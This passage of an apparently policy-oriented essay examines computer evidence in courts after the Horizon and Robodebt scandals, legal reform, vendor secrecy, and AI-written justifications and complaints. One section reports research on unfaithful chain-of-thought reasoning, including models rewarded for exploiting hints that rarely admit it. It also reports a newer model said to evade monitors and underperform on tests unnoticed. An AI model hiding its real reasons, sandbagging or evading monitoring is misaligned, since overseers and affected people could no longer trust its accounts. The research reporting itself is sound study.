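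The presumption can also lead a court to misjudge the probability of error. Suppose 12,000 branches each balance their accounts 12 times a year, and the software shows a large false shortfall once in every 10,000 accounts. It is right 99.99% of the time but still produces about 14 false shortfalls a year. If staff steal comparable sums in another 14 branches, half of the large shortfalls are false. A court that knows only that the system is nearly always right might think an error is very unlikely in the case before it, even though the chance is one in two.

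The repeal mattered less than it may seem. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer, told the Lords about a postmistress in Northumberland whom the Post Office prosecuted in 1998, when section 69 was still in force. She received the letter overturning her conviction in February 2026. The old test was also easy to meet. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the shop's tills and central computer had been working, and held that such a witness need not be a computer expert, a standard that a Fujitsu engineer would easily have met.

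As a prosecutor, the Post Office also repeatedly failed in its existing duty to disclose material that might undermine its case. Changing the presumption would not have helped the many subpostmasters who pleaded guilty, unless it had made the Post Office examine its evidence before charging anyone.

### What has happened to reform

In its call for evidence, which ran from 21 January to 15 April 2025, the government proposed limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as accounts from a system like Horizon or the results of automated fraud detection. The reform would not cover text messages, photographs, breathalyser readings or data extracted from phones. The government promised to publish a summary of the responses, but ministers still had no proposal when the Lords debated the Victims and Courts Bill in February 2026.

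Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, then moved an amendment to restore section 69. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records the argument that the presumption in effect reverses the criminal burden of proof in some cases. JUSTICE, a law reform charity, supported the change in its briefing *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), which pointed to the future use of AI and deepfakes in criminal cases.

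Chakrabarti returned on 10 March with a different text, Amendment 21. It would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. It would also have required court rules to provide a reasonable opportunity for challenge. Arbuthnot had met the justice minister, Baroness Levitt, and got the impression that she meant to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules. Parallel Parliament records that Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment, saying that she trusted the minister to continue. The Bill became law without it.

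The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which makes those rules, did not discuss computer evidence at its next meeting, according to its *Minutes* (2026) for 20 March. On 1 May it approved draft amendments, with adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. The committee's minutes do not reproduce the draft, but its *Agenda* (2026) describes the draft's purpose as encouraging compliance with existing conditions for admitting hearsay and direct evidence from the same computer.

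Those conditions come from sections 117 and 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. Section 117 deals with business records. Section 129 applies where a machine's statement depends on information that a person supplied. It requires proof that the information was accurate, but not that the software processed it correctly. Mr Latif, the subpostmaster who saw £2,000 vanish during a transfer between terminals, had entered the right figures, so better compliance with section 129 would not have exposed the fault that lost his money.

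The draft did not become law that summer. The committee signed *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* in June, and most of them came into force on 5 October. The rules contain nothing on computer evidence and leave the part on hearsay unchanged. The committee scheduled further meetings for 24 July and 2 October.

Court rules may be unable to remove the presumption. In June, the committee agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence was admissible, because that was a matter for the common law. The presumption is also common law, so abolishing it would probably take an Act of Parliament or a ruling by a senior court. Arbuthnot accepted that the minister's approach would leave the presumption in place.

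### The case for keeping a presumption

Successive governments have defended the presumption on grounds of cost and delay. A Conservative minister, Viscount Camrose, and his Labour successor, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, made nearly the same argument in 2024. They said that almost every criminal case now involves computer evidence, so a duty to prove its reliability would slow down the courts. Baroness Kidron quotes both ministers in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* (2026). The rule committee also worried that the consequences could be severe if prosecutors had to prove in every case that a computer had worked correctly.

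This is a serious objection. Police may charge a driver after a database search shows no insurance, and thousands of such cases would need a technical witness if prosecutors had to prove that every database was reliable. Defendants who had no real doubt about the evidence would have a reason to demand that proof and hope the prosecution dropped the case. Victims and other defendants would wait longer for trial.

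Arbuthnot replied by citing a letter in which the minister had described practice abroad. According to the letter, French courts want proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, German courts rely on a system's output only if the system has passed formal tests, and Indian law sets a strict procedure for authenticating digital evidence. Arbuthnot pointed out that criminal justice still functioned in these countries. The comparison shows that a stricter rule is workable, but not that it would have caught Horizon's bugs. India's certificate requirement closely resembles the old section 69, and proof that a record is unaltered does not establish that the program calculated it correctly.

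Amendment 21 answered the objection about cost better, because it would have required proof only after a reasonable challenge. Most text messages and insurance records would have gone unchallenged. But a defendant would still have needed a basis for a challenge. According to Parallel Parliament, Kidron asked the minister how anyone could make a case without proper access to the system that had produced the evidence.

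A group of lawyers and computer scientists led by the barrister Paul Marshall had proposed a way round this in *Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence* (2021). The party relying on a system would first disclose its records of known errors and how it managed them. The court would require fuller proof of reliability only if those records raised doubts. The first stage would take little work for any organisation that keeps such records, and Fujitsu had kept them since the roll-out. An organisation with no such records would have to explain why, and a court might reasonably trust its system less.

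American judges have considered a narrower change. The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) published a draft Rule 707, under which machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the reliability test for expert witnesses if a human giving the same conclusion would have to meet it. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The committee reviewed the proposal at its May 2026 meeting (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

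### Three American cases on proprietary tools

American courts have ruled differently when a supplier claims that its software is a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged a six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin. The sentencing judge had mentioned his high-risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether someone will reoffend. Its developer would not disclose how it weighted the questionnaire answers, so Loomis argued that he could not challenge the tool's accuracy. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check the answers about himself and that the judge would have imposed the same sentence on other grounds. The court did require future reports to include a warning to judges about the tool's limits, including its secrecy, and barred judges from treating the score as decisive. The US Supreme Court declined to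 hear the case in 2017.

Teachers in Houston did better. Their school district used scores from EVAAS, a statistical program owned by the software company SAS, to judge how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and could dismiss teachers with low scores. The district had no means of checking the scores. It told teachers that a mistake could not be promptly corrected, because recalculating one teacher's score could change everyone else's. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial but rejected their other constitutional claims. The district settled that autumn, agreeing not to use scores that could not be independently verified to dismiss teachers, and paid $237,000 towards the union's legal fees.

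The teachers won this ruling without showing that any particular score was wrong. The judge accepted that SAS was entitled to keep its secrets, but said the district might then have to stop dismissing people based on secret scores. An institution facing that choice has a reason to negotiate for access before it buys a system.

*State v. Pickett* (2021) concerned DNA evidence in a New Jersey murder case. Prosecutors relied on TrueAllele, a program that calculates how likely it is that a particular person contributed to a mixed DNA sample. Corey Pickett's lawyers wanted independent experts to read the program's source code, which runs to about 170,000 lines. The company offered an inspection on restrictive terms, including a heavy financial penalty for leaks, which the defence called unworkable. The trial judge sided with the company, but an appeal court reversed the ruling and ordered access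 under a protective order, which lets experts examine material but not publish it. The appeal court ruled only on access and did not find that TrueAllele was wrong.

The protective order in *Pickett* shows that a court can accommodate trade secrets without denying the defence access. But it helped a defendant who had lawyers and expert support, in a murder case. In Houston, experts had restricted access to some of the software and still could not reproduce the scores. A learned model's source code would reveal even less, because its output depends mostly on the weights and the training data.

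### When the supplier has suppliers

Horizon had one main supplier, and the claimants knew whose records they needed. A public agency that buys an AI system today may buy it from an integrator, a company that builds products around another firm's language model. The model maker holds the weights and training data. The integrator writes the model's instructions and chooses which documents it can access. The agency supplies the case files and decides what to do with the output.

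Suppose such a system wrongly tells a housing department that a tenant is ineligible for support. The department can say it followed the product's recommendation. The integrator can blame the underlying model, and the model maker can say the integrator used the model for something it was not designed to do. All three may be sincere, because none of them can test the whole system alone. The tenant has to find out which of them is responsible before knowing whose records to ask for, and may not have a contract with any of them.

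Prosecutors are starting to use AI in the disclosure process, and the British government plans to modernise how they sift large volumes of digital material for documents that they must give the defence. Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* warns that these tools depend on proprietary models whose design prosecutors may be unable to see. In its example, an AI system searching five million documents for evidence of fraud might find the obvious terms but miss an ordinary-looking email that helps the defence. An entry in a bug log would be just as easy to miss, since it need not mention the accused or the branch. Better search could also find such an entry faster than any human team, but the defence couldn't tell whether the search had failed without knowing how it worked.

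Contracts can prevent outsiders from testing the model. Model makers' terms of use commonly forbid reverse engineering and attempts to bypass safeguards, and a researcher who breaks them may lose access. These terms have legitimate purposes, such as preventing theft and abuse, but they also forbid many of the methods an auditor would use. Goyal and colleagues showed in their auditing experiments that final answers alone may not reveal whether a developer is passing off another output as the model's own.

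Companies also retire models much faster than courts decide cases. Castleton's shortfalls dated from 2004, and the High Court did not rule on Horizon's reliability until 2019. Few commercial language models stay on sale for more than a few years. But companies can keep the models they retire. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. A court could in principle order a rerun on preserved weights if the integrator and the agency had also kept their instructions and data.

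### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act places some of these duties on organisations rather than on the person affected. Companies that supply high-risk systems, including many used for public benefits, employment and policing, must give the organisations using them enough information to interpret the output. These companies must also have written agreements with their component suppliers covering the information and technical access they need, which should make it harder for them to claim they don't know how the components work. Many free and open-source components are exempt from the agreement requirement.

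Under the Act, deployers (organisations that use a system) must assign competent people to oversee a high-risk system, monitor how it works and tell people when it helps make decisions about them. If deployers have reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the supplier and the authorities and suspend its use. They must also keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months. That may be long enough for someone who appeals promptly, but not for people who discover years later that they share a complaint.

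Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a decision based on such a system can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The seasonal worker in the earlier example might learn that her gap in employment had raised her score, which would help her appeal. But Article 86 does not entitle her to the training data, the error log or other people's results, so she would still struggle to show that the model had learned from thousands of wrongful refusals.

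These protections will take effect later than the Act originally planned. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain safety laws. The postponement does not name Article 86, which is in a separate chapter and was due to apply from August 2026. But the right it grants applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so it is debatable whether anyone can rely on that right before December 2027.

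Data protection law already gives some people a stronger position against vendor secrecy. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. If a company claims a trade secret, it must submit the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose.

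The EU has also changed the burden of proof directly, though only for some kinds of harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court orders it to, the court must presume that the product was defective, unless the defendant rebuts the presumption. Courts can also presume a defect where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These presumptions are close to the opposite of the English one. However, the directive covers injury, property damage and loss of data, so it would not help someone whose only loss was a refused benefit or a false debt.

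The AI Act also would not have applied to Horizon or Robodebt, the scandals that prompted this concern, because it excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. An institution could therefore face stricter duties for a learned model than for an ordinary accounting program whose output is used to send people to prison.

### Protection for outside testers

Laws that give rights to affected individuals do little for researchers who look for faults before anyone complains. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes two protections for these researchers. AI companies would promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. They would also promise not to suspend those people's accounts, and an independent body would decide who qualifies so that companies could not exclude their critics.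 Many software companies already give security researchers similar assurances.

American copyright law has not provided this protection. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against an exemption that would let people break digital locks to study bias and other faults in generative AI. It concluded that the main obstacles were companies' terms and control of accounts, which the exemption would not remove.

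A safe harbour would mainly help people test models that the public can already use. The public has no access to a welfare department's eligibility system, and a researcher who tests the underlying model will miss faults that come from the integrator's instructions or the department's data. The department could solve much of this by requiring suppliers, when it buys the system, to keep a log of known errors, preserve each version that makes decisions, and let independent testers and courts examine both. The EU has published model contract clauses for public buyers that include rights to information and audit, but their use is voluntary. Without such terms, a department may be unable to investigate a complaint even if it wants to.

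## Machine-written justifications

An institution that defends a wrong decision has to give a reason for it. The Post Office paid solicitors to write its letters blaming subpostmasters, and each letter took up somebody's time. A language model can now write one in seconds. The worry that this will prolong faulty automation rests on an argument in four steps:

1. A language model can write a plausible reason for almost any output.
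2. The reason it writes need not be what produced the output.
3. People trust reasons that are fluent and detailed.
4. A wrong output therefore becomes easier to defend.

A faithful explanation states what produced an output. An unfaithful one is hard to recognise by reading alone, because every detail in it may be accurate and it may even give a good reason for the decision, though not the one the system acted on.

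### Plausible reasons on demand

Suppose the department has a language model write to the seasonal worker from the earlier example, whose claim a learned model refused with a score of 0.74. The language model receives her file and the result but cannot see the scoring model's weights, so it looks for reasons in the file. It might write that she has reported no earnings since September and has not explained how she supports herself, and that the department therefore cannot be satisfied that she qualifies. These reasons fit the file, but the scoring model actually refused her claim because it had learned from thousands of wrongful refusals of people like her, which the file does not show.

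Language models have had this ability for years. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes an experiment in which readers rated arguments for or against political positions written by GPT-3, a model from 2020, as persuasive as those written by people. Models also argue for wrong answers. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites a finding by Turpin and colleagues that models rationalised answers they had taken from superficial cues in the question.

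An invented reason is much harder to refute when the decision involves judgement than when the law sets a fixed income test. Under a fixed test, the seasonal worker can still rebut any letter with a bank statement, so "almost any output" goes too far.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

A language model can also make the decision itself and then explain it. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If that text reflected the model's actual reasons, an official or court could read it to learn why the model refused a claim.

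In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave two models multiple-choice exam questions, once as written and once with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. Some hints said that an expert favoured the answer, and others appeared to leak the answer key. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. In a further test, models that had been rewarded in training for exploiting the hints mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

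Other researchers got better results. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of such cues 59% of the time, against 7% for a DeepSeek model that had not been trained to reason at length. Young repeated the hint experiment on 12 models whose weights are public, always hinting at a wrong answer. The models followed the hint in 10,276 cases and acknowledged it in 69.7% of them, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double Anthropic's figure. As possible reasons for the difference, Young suggests more explicit hints, a change in the model and a broader test for acknowledgement. Classifying the same answers differently raised the overall rate to 82.6%. Rates that vary this much are a poor guide to how often any particular system would mislead, but no model in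 these tests was reliably faithful.

How often models acknowledged a hint depended heavily on its type. The rate was lowest, at 35.5%, for a hint that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. If a department uses a language model to review contested decisions and the model can see the original refusal, it might follow that refusal and then justify the result as though it had considered the claim afresh. Exam questions are very different from welfare files, so this possibility still needs to be tested in real reviews.

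Claimants would usually see only the final answer, which was less informative than the chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched both texts for words connected with the hint. In 55.4% of the cases where a model had followed the hint, the words appeared in its reasoning but not in its answer. In another 11.8% they appeared in neither, so someone reading only the answers would have missed the hint about two-thirds of the time. One OpenAI model mentioned it in none of 819 answers. These omissions are not necessarily concealment, since answers to multiple-choice questions can be short and keyword searches miss paraphrases. But a refusal letter is also a short text drawn from longer reasoning, and whoever writes it chooses what to leave out.

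An institution that keeps the full reasoning could compare it with the letter, but this may be less useful with newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its flagship model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, says Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. It could deliberately underperform in tests without OpenAI's monitors noticing. The accompanying model card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

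OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. A welfare department would have no reason to give that instruction, so the results are weak evidence that an ordinary refusal would come with a misleading chain of thought. They are still a reason not to treat a chain of thought as a dependable record for a court.

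For some decisions, software can guarantee a faithful explanation. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into program code and ordinary software runs it, so the code shows how the answer was reached. A department could decide an income test this way and print the calculation in its letter, and a claimant who saw £13,000 divided by 13 would know what had gone wrong. The method does not work for open-ended questions that nobody can write as code, and a plausible letter is hardest to refute on those questions.

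### Whether readers believe it

A recent test of AI persuasion suggests that people are easily impressed by a lot of detail. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 typed conversations. In the first study, British participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000, but the AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did.

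In a later study, professional fundraisers and an AI each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the fundraisers' firm had worked for years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had been coached on its methods. Opinions shifted more in conversations with more factual claims, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false.

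This supports the worry about trust, but participants had no personal stake in the topics, whereas someone refused a benefit knows her own circumstances and wants the money. The AI's effect on opinions had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. An institution may not need people to stay persuaded, since a person who misses a one-month deadline to appeal has lost even if she later becomes suspicious. The more important readers may be the supervisor who signs off the letter, the minister who receives a briefing and the journalist who asks for comment, because they don't know the claimant's circumstances.

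Research on persuading people of factual mistakes is more relevant to correcting faulty automation. In the first experiment of *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and paid human persuaders tried to talk quiz takers into right or wrong answers. Claude was more persuasive in both cases, even though the quiz takers earned money for accuracy.

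Explanations written without any instruction to persuade have a similar effect. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 308 people answered questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, including the incorrect ones. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

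Explanations can also help readers catch mistakes. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, gave people mazes to solve with an AI that sometimes chose the wrong exit. Explanations reduced blind trust when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze unaided. By that standard, a letter that shows its arithmetic is useful to a claimant because she can check it, unlike a statement that the department has carefully weighed all the circumstances.

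### Deloitte's report on automated welfare penalties

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework is an automated system, in use since 2018, that suspends payments and applies penalties when jobseekers fail to meet the conditions of their benefits. In December 2024, with Robodebt still a recent memory, the government commissioned the consultancy Deloitte to check whether the system was operating as intended. Deloitte was to compare the system's code with the legislation and the department's policies. The contract was worth A$439,000, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025).

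In *Remove payment suspensions now after damning Deloitte report*, the welfare charity federation ACOSS pointed out that Deloitte, in its final report of 4 July 2025, could give no assurance that the system operated lawfully, and that the system applied penalties automatically without sufficient safeguards.

On 22 August a journalist from the Australian Financial Review put questions to the department on behalf of Christopher Rudge, a welfare academic who had noticed that some of the report's references looked wrong. Emails and letters that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released show that he had found citations to two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. A journal article attributed to Carolyn Adams did not seem to exist either. Another article was real, but the report gave it the wrong title.

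Deloitte said in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance (2025) released, that its staff had used AI for three tasks. With the department's consent, they used a tool based on ChatGPT to help analyse the system's code. Near the end, they also used AI to complete and format the citations and to shorten a summary of the Amato case against Robodebt. The citation work produced false references, and the summary contained errors.

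Deloitte also told the Department of Finance that it had informed its client, the employment department, of the cause. In a letter dated 8 September, a deputy secretary at the employment department wrote that nobody had told the department that generative AI was responsible, and asked Deloitte to correct the record. She demanded the return of the final instalment of A$97,587.11, a little over a fifth of the contract's value, and Deloitte agreed to repay it.

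Deloitte's account of its own checks also changed. The September letter said that staff had reviewed the AI's output and caught some of the errors. On 14 October, Deloitte's chief executive apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025).

The department published a corrected version on 3 October, just before a long weekend in much of the country, as the news site Region noted. The department's notice described "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes", while Region counted more than a dozen errors. Deloitte said a comprehensive review under its chief risk officer had left every finding and recommendation unchanged. The department replaced the report again on 3 February 2026 to make further corrections, according to its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

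Deloitte's main conclusion was probably right. It rested on comparing code with law, so it did not depend on whether a cited book about administrative justice existed. Austaxpolicy reported that the Commonwealth Ombudsman had separately found cancellations of payments under the framework to be unlawful. But readers now need the Ombudsman's finding to trust Deloitte's. The first version of Deloitte's report did not disclose that a language model had helped with the code analysis, and once readers knew that nobody had properly checked the footnotes, they had reason to question the parts they couldn't check themselves.

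The case only partly fits the argument about machine-written justifications, because the false references appeared in a criticism of an automated system, not a defence of one. The department could have used them as an excuse to dismiss the report. Instead, it said it had begun work on the urgent recommendations. The Post Office, which treated every weakness in its critics' evidence as a reason to carry on, might have acted differently.

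The errors got past Deloitte's reviewers and the client's officials, and an outsider exposed them seven weeks after the date on the report. He could do so because anyone can look up a reference. Sources made participants in Kim's study more careful about wrong answers, but a false source is no safeguard until someone tries to find it. By contrast, a claimant may be the only outsider who ever reads the reasons in her refusal letter, and she cannot look up why a model scored her at 0.74.

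### The price of a tailored refusal

Large institutions have always been able to send everyone the same letter, but answering a particular person's points used to require an official who had read the file. If that takes 40 minutes, writing tailored letters at Robodebt's late-2016 pace of 20,000 notices a week would have occupied about 360 full-time staff. If a language model can produce each letter for five pence, a week's letters cost £1,000.

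This removes a practical limit on how many complaints an institution can reject with an individual answer. It also removes two modest safeguards. An official who had to write the reasons also had to open the file, and might notice that the decision was wrong. People who received identical letters could compare them and realise they had the same problem. If a faulty model refuses a thousand seasonal workers and a language model gives each of them a different reason drawn from her own file, comparing the letters won't reveal the common cause.

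Machine-written letters could equally help claimants, because many existing letters explain decisions badly. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI policy and research, says that few Americans appeal against refused health insurance claims partly because they can't understand the explanations they receive. A language model could tell each patient in plain words which rule the insurer had applied and which document was missing. Whether it does depends on what information the insurer gives the model and what the insurer asks it to write.

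### Complainants with the same tools

Complainants can use language models too, and some do. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) examined 687,241 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which forwards complaints about banks and lenders to the companies. By 2024, about 18% showed signs of machine-written text. *Generative complaints*, an analysis of British complaint numbers, also cites this figure.

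The tools seem to help complaints succeed. An early study by Shin and Kim, which *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* summarises, found that 56% of probably AI-written complaints won compensation, against 37% of the others. That comparison could mislead if the people who used AI had stronger cases or more education. In *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2026) analysed over 1.1 million complaints with a statistical method designed to separate the tool's effect from the effect of who uses it. They estimate that using a language model raised the chance of a favourable result by 6.9 percentage points. They also found signs that the tools attracted people who would otherwise have done worse.

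If better writing alone changes the outcome, companies had been turning down some people because of how they wrote. Better writing helps those people, but their success is little evidence that companies are correcting faulty automation, since a company can compensate people who write well without fixing its software.

American patients could challenge many more health insurance refusals than they do. Insurers refused nearly 20% of claims under Affordable Care Act plans in recent years, including about 73 million in 2023, and patients appealed fewer than 1% of the refusals, according to the broadcaster KQED. In Medicare Advantage, a privately run version of the public insurance for older people, patients who appeal win more than 80% of the time, according to the research group KFF, cited by Healthcare Dive.

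Companies and charities now sell or give away AI-written appeals. PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals* describes Claimable, which charges $50 and, by its own count, gets the refusal reversed for about three in four users. That rate is no better than what Medicare Advantage patients already achieved. The comparison is rough because the plans and patients differ, but it suggests that the main benefit is getting people to appeal at all. Fewer than 730,000 of those 73 million refusals now lead to an appeal. If 5% did and only half succeeded, about 1.8 million would be overturned.

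There is little direct evidence on the quality of these letters. McCarthy, Ramalingam and colleagues (2026) tested appeal letters from four models in *Decreasing Administrative Effort Related to Non-Approval of Image-guidED Procedures*, but they used a simulated case, so the results can't show whether a real insurer would pay. Doctors are also using AI to prepare requests and appeals, according to Stanford Law School's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*. Counterforce Health, a nonprofit that writes appeals for free, sends copies to state insurance regulators to alert them to patterns of refusal. This could do more to correct faulty automation than any single appeal, because a regulator can act on the method behind the refusals.

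### What reaches ombudsmen and tribunals

Ombudsmen investigate complaints about public bodies after the body itself has rejected them. The briefing *Demand across the public service ombudsman landscape* (PHSO, 2025), by the ombudsman for the NHS in England and UK government departments, compares six British schemes and finds that the number of complaints they considered rose by between 16% and 42% in two years. Three of the six have noticed more submissions written with AI. PHSO says these can add to the volume and include inaccuracies.

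The pattern is similar elsewhere. The European Ombudsman (2026) handled 54% more complaints in 2025 than the year before, and believes this is partly because chatbots suggest the office to people who ask for help. Australia's Fair Work Commission, which hears workplace disputes, estimates that its workload has grown 70% in three years, partly because of AI, according to The Next Web's *Australia's workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload*.

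It is uncertain how much of this is due to AI. *Generative complaints* collected monthly figures from a dozen British complaints bodies and found a broad rise, but none of the bodies had formally analysed AI's role. The paper calls the evidence circumstantial and anecdotal, and notes that people may have more to complain about.

The extra complaints are not obviously bad. Four British ombudsmen upheld between 71% and 86% of the complaints they ruled on, and Scotland's rate had risen over three years. But these rates cover only cases that survived screening. The European figures suggest that screening now removes a larger share, since the office received 54% more complaints but opened only 19% more inquiries.

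Some AI-written submissions waste time, whether they come from complainants or respondents. Which?'s *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'* reports a warning from a senior official at Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service that "excessive or uncritical use" of AI is causing delays. Nearly Legal's *AI issues in the First Tier Tribunal (Property Chamber) and Upper Tribunal* (2026) reports that landlords, rather than the leaseholders who brought the cases, have caused most of the problems with AI in an English property tribunal.

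Institutions are deciding how to respond to complaints written with AI. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* (2026) reminds public agencies that AI can help vulnerable people put complaints into words and make them easier for agencies to understand. Britain's Property Ombudsman will not require people to declare that they used AI, according to The Negotiator's *Consumers won't have to declare use of AI, rules Ombudsman*. The law firm CMS, in *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints*, suggests that organisations consider set formats and reasonable word limits. Such limits would save reading time, but they would give an institution an advantage if it imposed them on complainants and not on its own replies.

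### Who gains when both sides write cheaply

AI tools that draft an appeal in minutes at little cost help complainants more than institutions at the start of a dispute. Institutions could already pay people to write for them, as an insurer does with its legal department, while many of the people they refused gave up because the appeal process was too long or confusing.

Later on, the advantage depends on who has the evidence. A Robodebt recipient with old payslips needed to know that averaging was unlawful and how to say so to a tribunal, and a chatbot could have helped with both. Lee Castleton needed Fujitsu's records. A chatbot might have told him to ask for an error log, which would have helped him a great deal in 2006, but it could not have told him what the log contained. It could also have improved his letters, but the Post Office's replies would probably have improved too.

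An institution that has the final say on complaints about its own errors can answer every letter and change nothing. An independent tribunal can overrule it, but tribunals' capacity has not grown with the number of complaints. If an ombudsman can decide 10,000 cases a year and receives 15,000, someone who complains at the end of the second year will wait a year for a decision. Delay benefits whichever side the existing decision favours, so a department that can keep collecting a disputed debt during an appeal gains from a long queue. If the debt is frozen until the appeal is heard, the queue costs the department money and gives it a reason to stop issuing incorrect debts.

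On this evidence, language models that made appeals and complaints easier to write would probably have shortened Robodebt but done little about Horizon. More welfare recipients would have appealed, and the department would have lost more often and at greater expense, although it had already ignored many defeats. Subpostmasters had complained often but lacked proof, and a language model writing for them would have had no more access to Fujitsu's files than they did.

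## Using AI to examine the system itself

An AI-assisted audit could produce the kind of evidence that Lee Castleton lacked. In such an audit, AI does much of the reading, testing or counting needed to examine a system, its rules or its results. People can do this work without AI, but it takes them a long time. Robert Worden, the Post Office's expert in the Horizon litigation, put the number of documents about the system at more than 100,000, according to *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019).

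### The steps of an audit

An audit of a system like Horizon or Robodebt could go through four steps:

1. Read the code and the error logs. A language model summarises what each part of the program does, groups incident tickets that describe similar symptoms, and lists faults that engineers closed without recording a fix.
2. Compare the program's rules with the law. The model finds the part of the statute that governs each calculation and reports where the two differ.
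3. Rerun past decisions. The auditor writes a separate program that follows the law, probably with the model's help, feeds it the facts of old cases and compares its results with the original ones.
4. Test quantities that should never change. Moving money from one account to another should leave the total the same, for example, so a changed total means that something has gone wrong.

If the system is a learned model, the first two steps yield little because its weights contain no rule to read, but the other two still work.

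Charles Cipione, the expert IT witness for the Post Office inquiry, showed how much error records can reveal when he went through Horizon's early ones. Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal inquiry's expert IT witness 'troubled' by his findings* reports that the inquiry heard of thousands of errors, 45% of which the supplier had attributed to Horizon's design or development. Cipione was most troubled by an incident concerning the integrity of the accounting data. The Post Office and the supplier had agreed to start the roll-out before the problem was fixed, and he could not tell from the documents why they later closed the incident. A language model could search thousands of tickets for incidents closed without a clear reason and give a person a list short enough to check.

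### Robodebt's arithmetic

In a hypothetical case, a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of a financial year, then lost her job and spent the other 13 on Newstart Allowance, Australia's main unemployment benefit at the time. She is single with no children. She earned nothing while on benefit and reported this correctly, so she owes the government nothing.

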